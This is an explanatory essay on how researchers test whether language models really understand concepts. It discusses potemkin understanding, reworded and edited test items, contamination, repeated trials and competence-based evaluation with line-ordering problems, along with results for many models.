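A model could get these tasks wrong because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, like the person who believes in 5-8-5, or because it has conflicting ideas. To find out which, the researchers asked nine models (the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) for five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each example to the model that had written it and asked whether it was a true instance. They counted how often the answer conflicted with the kind of example the model had been asked to write.

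They also devised a procedure that needs no human graders. It starts with questions from MMLU, a large benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model gets one right, it writes five more questions about the same concept, answers them, and writes a subtly wrong version of each answer. Then the model grades the answers in new queries, and any grade other than the expected one counts as a potemkin.

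The published scores for both procedures are doubled as well. The table gives the plain percentages.

| Model | Disagreed about its own examples | Gave its own answers an unexpected grade |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.5% | 41% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 | 9.5% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 | 30.5% | 18% |
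| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Overall | 11% | 31% |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins come from incoherence as well as wrong ideas. This fits GPT-4o, and it fits Claude 3.5 in game theory, where the model's judgments contradicted its own examples about as often as random answers would. But Claude 3.5 also made the fewest mistakes in generation and editing. Gemini failed all the game theory generation tasks that counted towards its rate, yet its judgments contradicted only 8% of its own game theory examples, so incoherence can't be the main reason for its failures.

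The two columns also rank the models differently. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o look worst in the first and among the best in the second. o3-mini, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem in writing before answering), almost never disagreed about its examples but gave a third of its answers an unexpected grade. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* notes this mismatch for reasoning models but doesn't explain it.

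The prompts may be part of the explanation. They required the grader to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning, so a strict grader could reject a correct answer that was badly argued. They also required errors to be "subtle". If a model tried to add an error but left the answer correct, then graded it as correct, the procedure counted a potemkin even though the grade was right. A model that accepted everything would give an unexpected grade half the time, not far from the 41% to 43% of the three worst models.

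The researchers call their overall figure of 0.62 a lower bound on potemkins. They argue that when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection must be wrong, and that some wrong answers will also go undetected. This argument could at best support the plain figure of 31%. If the grader caught every failure, the true rate would be 31%, and 0.62 would be double the true rate.

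Their published example does show a real contradiction. The model had correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather, and answered that the two people were third cousins. That answer is right, because the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both people. But the model rejected the answer when grading it.

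### People who can define what they can't use

The researchers gave none of these tasks to people, apart from the experts who supplied and checked answers. They respond to the objection that the tasks might be too hard for anyone by showing sample errors that people who understand the concept wouldn't make. They chose the samples for that purpose, so the samples can't show how often people would fail. The LessWrong post's author also objects that students memorise definitions to pass exams, and wishes there had been a human baseline, but doubts that people would do as badly as the models.

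Physics teachers have known for decades about the gap between defining a concept and using it. Newton's third law says that when two objects push on each other, the forces are equal. Students can recite the law and use it in numerical problems, then insist that in a collision a heavy truck pushes harder on a light car than the car pushes back. *Newton's Third Law of Motion* (Zahopoulos, 2016) reports that graduate engineering students who took a standard test of such questions could not apply the law correctly in most situations. When the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur gave the test to his own students, one asked whether she should answer the way he had taught them or the way she usually thought.

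Mathematics teachers distinguish a student's concept definition from the concept image, the pictures and examples the student associates with a word. *Different views*, a study of how students think about functions, describes earlier findings that students' definitions differed considerably from the images they used. Parts of an image can also contradict each other without the student noticing, because different contexts call up different parts. Researchers call this compartmentalization, and it sounds very much like the incoherence that Mancoridis and colleagues regard as foreign to people. A student might define a function as a rule with one output for each input, then reject a valid function because its graph has a gap. *Surprises from mathematics education research* cites Edwards and Ward's 2004 paper, among others, for the finding that students don't move easily from the image to the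 definition.

The test with self-written examples has a human version. In *How accurately can students evaluate the quality of self-generated examples* (Zamary, Rawson and Dunlosky, 2016), students wrote examples of concepts from social psychology and then judged them. They gave entirely wrong examples full credit more often than no credit, and showing them the definition didn't help. However, their mistake was to approve of their own bad examples, while a model counts as incoherent when its judgment of an example contradicts what it set out to write. The study is therefore good evidence that people can't always apply a definition, even when they can see it, but weaker evidence that they contradict themselves as models do.

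A definition therefore looks like a poor keystone for people too, and some researchers who study concept learning don't use it as one. Williams and Roop (2025), in *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples*, define conceptual learning as distinguishing new examples from non-examples and extending the concept to new cases, which is close to the classification task.

Still, the physics students' errors support the claim that human misunderstandings can be regular enough to test for, even when a definition doesn't reveal them. Many students make the same mistake about the truck, and a teacher who knows this can write a question that exposes it. To show that models differ from people in this respect, researchers would have to test the same people and models on both the definitions and the tasks, then compare their mistakes.

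The formal theory also doesn't allow for slips. A person who knows the 5-7-5 rule may still miscount a line, and under a strict reading that one error means the person's *f* isn't *f*\*. Chomsky would have attributed the miscount to performance, and Anselmi and colleagues would have estimated how often such errors occur. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects more broadly to treating cognitive abilities as all or nothing, because any significant gap between people and a model would then prove that the model lacked the ability altogether.

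### A larger keystone

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated some of this. They accept that a teacher might not trust a student who can define the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. In the conference version of the paper, they describe someone who understands haiku as able to define it "and provide a few examples", which is more than they required of the models.

They therefore simulated larger keystones, in which a model had to define the concept and classify *k* examples correctly. They credited it with understanding the concept if it then got ten further classification questions right. Among models that did better than chance, the average rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four examples, which they call a modest gain.

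It is a doubling, and the standard is strict. A model that answers each such question correctly 91% of the time, independently of the others, will get ten in a row right only 39% of the time. An average of 0.40 is therefore compatible with fairly high accuracy on individual questions. Still, a teacher who had heard a student give a correct definition and four correct applications would expect the student to do better than that, and would probably be right.

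The larger keystones are also closer to a real exam. An economics exam sets problems as well as asking for definitions, so showing that definitions alone are a poor test doesn't show that the exam is. The researchers write that their potemkin rates "invalidate using existing benchmarks as measures of understanding". But their only evidence from existing exam questions comes from the automated procedure, which has the problems described above. The experiment does support a warning about construct validity: a model's correct explanation of a concept is weak evidence that it can use the concept.

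### Models of 2026

The error rates from 2025 are out of date for current models. Work from 2026 suggests that the gap narrows in stronger models but doesn't always close. That work used different tasks, so it can't show how much the error rates on the original tasks would have fallen.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) comes nearest to a comparison between generations. It tested two small OpenAI models on a classic economics problem in which competing sellers choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out in only one of 135. Its successor, GPT-5-mini, carried one out in 7% to 26% of cases, depending on the instructions. With the best-performing instructions, it described correct strategies and carried them out equally often, at 25.9%, and the paper reports that the gap between the two closed. Yet its table lists a gap of 14.8%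 for that condition. Both figures can be right if the model sometimes described a correct strategy without following it and at other times followed one without describing it. Each condition had only 27 cases, so a few different answers would change the result.

*InvestPhilBench* (2026) tests whether models can apply the principles of expert investors as well as describe them. Weaker models have much lower overall scores when applying the principles than when describing them. In the strongest current models, the gap appears instead between the overall score and a separate measure. Investing is a narrow field, but the result suggests that an overall score can stop showing the gap while it still exists.

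Models may know even the definitions less well than the 94.2% figure suggests. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models definitions that had been altered to make them wrong, and no model caught the error in 69 of them. Both reasoning models accepted another 78 that at least one other model rejected. One altered definition stated that a standby component takes over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure must be in the primary component. The reasoning models seem to have filled in the missing words from what they already knew. An expert reading quickly might make some of the same errors.

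The evidence is mixed on whether models misunderstand concepts the way people do. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) covers both errors that people avoid and errors that copy human biases. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 models to repeat two experiments in which people listed the properties of abstract concepts. The models mentioned inner states less often than people do, and their lists resembled one another's far more than they resembled people's. Larger models were no closer to people. But when the models rated concepts, they showed a reasonable grasp of the categories. The lists record associations, and a model could have unusual associations with a word and still use it correctly.

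## The same questions varied and repeated

Mancoridis and colleagues compared two tasks, defining a concept and using it. Other testers change much less, rewording a question that a system has already answered, replacing it with a new one of the same difficulty, or asking it again. A system that really has the ability should score about the same each time, but testers can't tell from its score on one fixed set of questions whether it would.

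### Rewording and editing test items

Software engineers often test a program by giving it inputs and checking the outputs, without looking at the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this practice to language systems. Its method, CheckList, is a grid. Each row is an ability, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and each column is one of three types of test. The table shows one example of each type, with the failure rate of a Google program that judged whether a text was positive, negative or neutral.

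| Type of test | Example | Requirement | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | The program calls it positive or neutral | 90.4% |
| Invariance | Change "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | The judgment stays the same | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to a tweet to an airline | The judgment doesn't become more positive | 34.6% |

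Minimum functionality tests are small, simple tests with known answers. The other two types don't need reference answers, because the tester only compares the program's judgments before and after a change to the input. Invariance tests use equivalent presentations, which are different wordings of a problem with the same correct answer. A program that called every tweet neutral would pass all the invariance tests, so these tests are not enough on their own.

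CheckList also showed differences between models that their overall scores didn't. On GLUE's task of deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, BERT scored 91.1% and RoBERTa 91.3%. Ribeiro and colleagues gave both models pairs of questions about somebody's life before and after becoming, say, an agent. BERT wrongly treated every pair as duplicates, and RoBERTa got them all right. But when one question was just the passive version of the other, RoBERTa failed 98.6% of the time and BERT 65.8%. These failure rates are from 2020, but researchers still use the method. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's rewordings to large language models.

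A contrast set takes the opposite approach to an invariance test. Experts make small edits to an existing test item, usually so that the correct answer changes. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Colonel Collins who "followed a normal progression once she was picked" as an astronaut. The system has to say which event came first. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order.

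The edits are meant to break shortcuts. In one well-known entailment dataset, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples of entailment, so a system can learn to rule out entailment whenever one of them appears. A small edit changes the correct answer but leaves such cues in place. A system gets credit for a contrast set only if it answers every item correctly, much as Elazar and colleagues required correct answers to both sentences of a Winograd pair. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and the models of the time scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original items. One person could produce 1,000 edited items in about a week, though the pace varied a lot between datasets.

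A system that ignores the word that determines the answer will pass an invariance test and fail a contrast set, while one that overreacts to irrelevant words may do the reverse. Passing both doesn't prove that a system has the ability, since no editor can try every change. Gardner and colleagues advise editors not to look for changes that make a particular model fail, because the test would reflect that model's quirks.

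### New arithmetic problems for old ones

Arithmetic word problems became the standard case for this kind of testing. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, has about 8,500 school problems that take a few steps to solve. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on it in 2023. By then the problems and their solutions had been on the web for two years, so contamination could explain part of any high score.

In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write roughly 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k. They matched these to GSM8K in the share of people who could solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Several families of models did worse on the new problems. The largest drop was 13 percentage points in the first version of the paper and 8 in a revised one. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's problems tended to lose more, which suggests they had partly memorised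 those problems. The leading models of the time lost very little. Even the models that lost most could still solve many problems they had never seen, so contamination had inflated their scores but did not account for all of their ability.

GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published later that year, varied the old problems instead. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The models' scores differed between versions of the test and were usually lower than on the original problems, especially when the numbers changed. The researchers also tried adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of them are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some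 models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such clauses lowered scores by up to 65%.

Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that chance could explain much of the variation between versions. Each version has only 100 questions. If a model gets 90% right on average, the standard error is three percentage points, so it should score between 84% and 96% on about 95% of versions, even if the wording makes no difference. The range is narrower if some questions are much harder than others. A model that scores 93% on the original problems and averages 90% on the new ones may therefore not have got worse. If the new numbers are larger than the old ones, a real drop may just reflect harder sums. But the biggest drops from irrelevant clauses are far too large to be chance, and adding those clauses doesn't make the sums harder.

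Those results are for models from 2023 and 2024. For newer models, the closest evidence on irrelevant details comes from SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice text questions, including trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The benchmark's website has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model tested. Such a model still gets some trick questions wrong, but apparently about as many as people do.

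Another way to avoid contamination is to use an exam that is newer than the model's training data. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) describes testing two OpenAI models, whose training data ended in October 2023, on a mathematics exam that first appeared online in May 2024. The researchers also found that when they repeated the same questions, some answers that had been right were now wrong.

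Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, use repetition to check the questions themselves. They ask six models each question 20 times and flag questions on which weaker models do clearly better than stronger ones. Some of these have a wrong reference answer or a faulty scoring rule, but a person still has to check each one. The number of flagged questions depends partly on which models the tester uses. The method flagged 3.8% of GSM8K's questions with six models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, but 28.1% with a mixed group of models.

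### Easy questions asked again

A model that answers a question correctly once may get the same question wrong the next time, because most language models choose their words partly at random. To measure this, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026) built a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, and tested 18 models on it. In one question, the model is shown a neon sign and must give the colour of the third letter of each word.

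The questions form 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has an original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout but the same logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries, or 16 right answers in total. Models can't search the web or run code.

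The best five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Under the stricter rule they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. The best five all scored 100% on a more lenient measure, which requires only one success in four tries. Apart from lucky guesses, then, these five failed mostly because they didn't reliably use an ability they had.

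Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) found similar differences on much harder questions about scientific images. The company gave every model each of 161 tasks three times. Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with all three answers right on 103 tasks. Some other models solved about as many tasks at least once, but less consistently.

The scores on Humanity's First Exam don't measure how often models fail on simple questions in everyday use, because questions that models always get right were excluded. Kelly and colleagues wanted failures to look absurd, a criterion they call "Shock Value", and they kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. Gardner and colleagues advised against this kind of selection, although using five models from three companies makes the test less dependent on any one model's quirks.

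The human figures need similar care. Each original question was included only if at least three of four human raters answered it correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. That is lower than the best models' single-try scores, even though the selection rule guaranteed an average of at least 75%. People also change their answers. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an experiment with questions such as where Chicago is in relation to Ali after Ali faces the city and then turns right. The researchers repeated the questions each person had got wrong, and people's answers were only moderately consistent. Because the researchers repeated only those questions, the experiment can't show how often people would get an easy question right 16 times in a row.

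### How errors add up

The gap between single-try and all-tries scores depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent of one another. The probability that it gets all 16 answers in a family right is

*p*¹⁶.

GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70), but it passed 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in relatively few families.

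Sixteen answers for each of 136 families make 2,176 answers, so an error rate of 2.2% means about 48 errors. The next table shows three ways those errors could be distributed.

| Distribution of the 48 errors | Families with at least one error | Families passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 41 | 70% |
| About five in each affected family | about 10 | 92% |
| Sixteen in each affected family | 3 | 98% |

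The single-try score is 97.8% in every row, and the middle row fits Astra's actual results. In that simplified case, the model gets about 29% of answers wrong in about ten families and none wrong in the others. The real errors are surely less tidy, but the calculation shows why neither score can replace the other. If errors were concentrated in this way rather than independent, someone who knew which kinds of question caused them could avoid using the model for those questions.

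The number of tries also matters. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get three answers in a row right 73% of the time, but 16 in a row only 19% of the time. So the all-tries scores on Humanity's First Exam and VIALS-AA wouldn't be comparable even if the tests were equally difficult.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that small error rates can add up over a task with many steps. If a model had a 97.8% chance of getting each step right, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, it would fail a 32-step task slightly more often than it succeeded. If the errors are concentrated as in the middle row of the table, the length of the task matters less than its content. A long task might include none of the troublesome kinds of step, while a task of only two such steps, each with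 a 71% chance of success, would fail about half the time. Humanity's First Exam contains no tasks with several steps, so it can't show which error pattern is closer to what happens in practice.

### Pictures and language

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Rojas reports that models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects in another 23%. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

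The test has 316 picture questions and 228 text questions, which accounts for some of the imbalance. Picture questions made up 58% of the test but at least 73% of the errors, so their error rate was at least about twice that of text questions.

So the headline figure of 85.8% is weak evidence of how well a model understands language. A model that gets the neon sign wrong may have understood that it should list the colour of each word's third letter, but misread a colour. Much of the text part doesn't mainly test language understanding either. For example, eight of its families involve manipulating symbols according to strict rules, and 13 involve obeying awkward restrictions, such as a required format. A model can understand such a restriction and still fail to keep to it. To judge language understanding from this test, one would need the all-tries scores for the families that depend on the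 meaning of a text.

But wording can matter even when the task looks purely visual. In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Trafton (2025) tested whether models could tell from pictures of objects on a table that, for instance, one object was to the left of another. Small changes to the prompt could lower the scores, even when the descriptions were logically equivalent. If a model answers correctly with one wording and wrongly with another, poor visual processing can't be the whole problem. Some of the errors that Kelly and colleagues attribute to vision may also depend on how the question was worded.

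The exam combines features of competence-based and challenge-based tests. It covers 20 kinds of ability, groups its questions into families and requires models to succeed on variants, as a competence-based test should. But some abilities get very little coverage, with only two families of questions for cause and effect and three for simple arithmetic. The exam also ranks models by a single figure, which is mostly what readers will see.

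### Languages invented for the test

Changing a name or a number in an old item makes a new one, but the type of problem is still familiar. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, went further and invented languages with rules that were unlikely to occur in any training data. They wanted to test the claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to follow which. They described each language in English and gave no examples of correct output, so a model that followed the rules must have used the meaning of the description.

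The study tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and a version of Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. Each produced 50 outputs for each set of rules. In one experiment, two prompts listed the same pairs of letters that are rare in English. One prompt asked for an ordinary English story, while the other described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely repeated the contents of the prompt, both conditions should have produced similar text. In GPT-4o's typical output, the rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the English story and 57% in the invented language. Llama, the only model without further training to follow instructions, hardly used the pairs in either condition.

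In a second experiment, the models had to add an irrelevant verb, marked with the ending "-qw", after each verb. When the prompt also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less closely related verbs. This is harder to explain by copying, since the prompt didn't say which verbs to use.

The translation tasks were the hardest. In one, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, and the other tense endings also changed places. The model had to follow about 15 such rules at once. All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, and Qwen with reasoning sometimes matched it exactly. A second task had about 17 rules and required an answer of mostly numbers and punctuation marks, none of which appeared in the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with reasoning typically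 scored 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06, and OLMo and Llama 0.

Contamination is an unlikely explanation for the successes. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They acknowledge that such a search can't rule out contamination, especially since the training data of some models isn't public. An exact translation under 15 unusual rules is also very unlikely to be a lucky guess, so even a few successes are good evidence that a model can apply rules that are new to it.

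Zimmerman and colleagues also note that the same or related models had done well on established benchmarks. OLMo, for example, had scored 87.6% on GSM8K but made no measurable progress on the harder translation task. They reject the explanation that their tasks simply test something different, because they regard this kind of abstraction as part of reasoning. They think it more likely that some benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, and cite GSM-Symbolic in support.

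Their results give a reason to doubt this argument. The models' difficulties depended less on the number of rules than on whether the answer could contain ordinary English. Writing a story in rare letter pairs involves only one main rule, but most models did worse at it than at the double verbs, which involve two or three. Producing text in an unfamiliar form may be an auxiliary task demand, and a model could fail at it despite understanding the rules. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that their experiments can't distinguish a model that hasn't grasped a rule from one that can't produce the right output. A low score on the translation task therefore doesn't show that a high score on GSM8K was undeserved. GSM1k is better evidence for that, because almost the only difference between its problems and GSM8K's is that the models hadn't seen them.

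## Ordering problems of growing length

Zimmerman and colleagues made their hardest tasks by adding many rules and requiring an unfamiliar kind of output, so a failure could have several causes. A test can also get harder while its rule and answer format stay the same. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) use the very simple problem of working out who is in front of whom in a line of people. They lengthen the line from four people to more than a thousand, and they reword each problem to see whether the model's answer changes.

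The ordering test is their main example of competence-based evaluation, a general method they published in October 2026. The method has five components. A generator produces problems of adjustable size that all follow one rule. A set of equivalent presentations gives different wordings of each problem without changing its answer. The other components are the model, a criterion for correct answers, and a competence condition that the model must meet.

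Number the presentations of a problem from 0 to *K*, and let *C*ₖ be 1 if the model answers presentation *k* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The condition for that problem is

*C*₀ = *C*₁ = … = *C*_K = 1.

The model must be right on every presentation of a problem, and to have the competence, it must do this for every problem in the family, however large. Jiang and Zhai call the condition necessary, so a failure counts against the model, but no number of successes proves that it has the competence.

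This definition is more exact than the 2021 one, in which Pustejovsky and colleagues required success across a conceptual domain but gave no measure of coverage. The domain is now whatever the generator can produce. It is also much smaller, since it involves one rule about order instead of everything a cook needs to know. Most parts of the method already existed. CheckList tested whether rewording changes an answer, GSM-Symbolic generated new versions of old problems, and in 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues counted how often a model was right on every paraphrase of a question. Jiang and Zhai combine these techniques and track how the results change as the problems get longer.

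### Four people in a line

Suppose that Mia, Tom, Ivy and Leo stand in that order, with Mia at the front. The generator compares each person with the next and shuffles the statements:

*Ivy is in front of Leo. Mia is in front of Tom. Tom is in front of Ivy. Is Mia in front of Leo?*

For the reworded version, it turns some of the statements round and shuffles them again:

*Ivy is behind Tom. Ivy is in front of Leo. Tom is behind Mia. Is Mia in front of Leo?*

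The answer is yes both times. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line. The right answer is no in half of the problems, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. Jiang and Zhai used nine lengths, doubling from 4 names to 1,024, with 200 pairs of problems at each length. A line of 1,024 people takes 1,023 statements to describe, or about 6,000 words.

The sample problem printed in the paper has no answer. The question is whether Heather is in front of Michelle, but the clues don't determine this because one of them puts Mark behind Donna when it should put Donna behind Mark. The error is probably only in the printed sample, because GPT-4.1 correctly answered all 200 of the reworded problems with 16 names.

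### Scoring answers in pairs

Let *R* be the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right, *D* the share in which it gets both wrong, and *U* the share in which it gets exactly one right. Then

*R* + *D* + *U* = 1,

mean accuracy = *R* + *U*/2,

invariance = *R* + *D*.

Invariance is the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer to both versions, correct or not. Only the pairs in *R* meet the competence condition.

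At 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 had an *R* of 56.8%, a *U* of 32.7% and a *D* of 10.5%. Its mean accuracy was therefore 56.8% plus half of 32.7%, or about 73.1%, and its invariance was 67.3%. A leaderboard would show nearly three quarters of its answers as correct, although it met the condition on little more than half of the pairs.

The two accuracies alone do not determine *R*. GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original problems and 68.5% of the reworded ones right, so *R* could have been anywhere from 46% to 68.5%. If its successes on the two versions had been unrelated, *R* would have been about 53% (0.775 × 0.685). The actual figure is only slightly higher, so at this length, success on one version was a poor predictor of success on the other.

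A model can also have high invariance while ignoring the question. If it says yes 90% of the time whatever the question, its two answers will match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. Jiang and Zhai therefore also correct invariance for chance, with a formula of the same form as Cohen's κ, which gives such a model a score of 0.

### Six models without written reasoning

In the main experiment, six models had to answer yes or no immediately. Jiang and Zhai set GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini to minimal reasoning effort, where they wrote no reasoning, and switched off reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen models. The table gives percentages over all nine lengths. For "left/right", the generator used the same lines of people but replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right".

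| Model | Front/behind: original | Reworded | Both right (*R*) | Invariance | Left/right: original | Reworded | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 90.0 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 89.8 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 70.9 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4 | 72.9 | 63.2 | 72.1 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 72.5 | 79.1 | 76.6 | 71.6 |
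| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 72.0 | 54.6 | 67.1 | 70.5 | 71.4 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 57.3 | 64.2 | 66.1 | 66.9 |

On the original front/behind problems, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 stayed at 94% or above up to 128 names, then fell to 77.5% and 76.0% at 1,024 names. Other models became unreliable with far fewer names. Qwen3.5-27B gave the same answer to both versions in 95% of pairs with four names, but in only 79% with eight.

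GPT-5 ranks first on the original problems, but GPT-4.1 ranks first on *R*. GPT-5-mini is less consistent than the two-point difference between its accuracies suggests. It got only the original right in 278 pairs and only the reworded version right in 314, and these changes nearly cancel out.

The change to "left/right" matters more. GPT-4.1 drops from second place to fourth on the original problems, while Qwen3.5-27B rises from third to first. GPT-4.1 answered yes to 78% of the original left/right problems, although half the right answers were no. Since the orderings were identical, this bias must depend on the vocabulary. Jiang and Zhai tried 31 vocabularies in all, some with invented words. Qwen3.5-27B scored about 87% with "more zorbic than", but every model tested did badly with the invented direction "vorpward of", even when the problem explained how its opposite worked. The familiar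 English pattern "more X than" may have helped with "zorbic", since it can compare things by an unknown quality.

Some of the disagreement would have occurred without any rewording. When Jiang and Zhai sent the same original problem twice, GPT-5-mini changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 33% for a reworded problem. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 4% and 12%. The wording therefore probably explains most of GPT-4.1's inconsistency, but a smaller part of GPT-5-mini's. Shuffling the statements made little difference to the GPT models' accuracy, but turning every statement round lowered it by about nine points for GPT-4.1 and about eleven for GPT-5.

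### Reasoning and longer lines

These results give little evidence of what a model can do when it works through a problem in writing. Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, on front/behind problems at four levels of reasoning effort, and added a line of 2,048 people.

| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 names: original | Reworded | Invariance | 2,048 names: original | Reworded | Invariance |
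|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 60.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 64.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 85.0 | 61.5 | 68.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 67.0 |

With medium or high effort, the model was almost perfect up to 1,024 names. At 2,048 names, with high effort, it solved 94% of the original problems but only 65% of the reworded ones. If all its answers could be scored, the published figures imply that it solved both versions in 126 of the 200 pairs, only the original in 62, only the reworded version in 4, and neither in 8. Random errors would have fallen more evenly across the two versions.

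Both the length and the rewording changed between 1,024 and 2,048 names, so the drop doesn't show that the model breaks down at some length in that range. Up to 1,024 names, the generator reversed a continuous run of statements at the back of the line. At 2,048 names, it gave each statement an even chance of being reversed, so "in front of" and "behind" alternated irregularly along the line. Scattered changes make problems harder even at the shorter lengths. With no reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 82.6% of the reworded problems right when the changes came in one run, and 74.9% when they were scattered. The near-perfect scores come from the easier kind of rewording. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that length alone can't explain the drop. Testing the model at 1,024 names with scattered changes and high effort would help separate the effects of length and rewording.

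The low-effort row shows why invariance should be reported alongside accuracy. At 2,048 names, the model gave matching answers in 82.5% of pairs, the highest figure in that column, but it was right on barely half of the reworded problems. Its chance-corrected score was only 0.05, which implies that it gave one of the two answers about 90% of the time. It also wrote less reasoning for these reworded problems, 910 tokens (words or pieces of words), than its average of 1,545 for the shorter ones.

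*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had already reported such a fall in effort. It gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which differed from model to model. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the puzzles required very long lists of moves, and that models which cut the list short could still write a compact program to solve the puzzle. One puzzle takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves at size *N*. At the comment's estimate of ten tokens per move, size eight needs about 2,550 tokens, and most models failed at or before that size. The comment accepts that this length was well within the models' actual limits, and attributes the failures partly to limits that the models only assumed they had.

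The ordering test avoids much of this dispute because its answer is a single word, but a model can still reach its token limit while reasoning. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B was almost always right when it finished. It scored 87.0% on the original problems and 79.1% on the reworded ones when unfinished answers were counted as wrong. The finished answers are more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the model understands ordering, while the scores that include unfinished answers matter more to a customer who has to pay for them.

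### What training changed

Jiang and Zhai then trained Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the six models, on other relations and tested it on front/behind. One of their two methods was ordinary fine-tuning on solved problems about relations such as seniority, arrival times and left/right. The model learned those relations perfectly but remained close to guessing on front/behind, getting 54.5% to 56.4% of the original problems right.

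The other method was reinforcement learning. The model produced four answers to each problem, and training made the correct ones more likely. Its accuracy on front/behind rose from 55.6% to 81.2% on the original problems and from 53.3% to 75.1% on the reworded ones, about as good as the untrained Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size. This gain took surprisingly little training. Only 28 of the 600 training steps changed the model, because a problem has no effect on training when its four answers are all right or all wrong.

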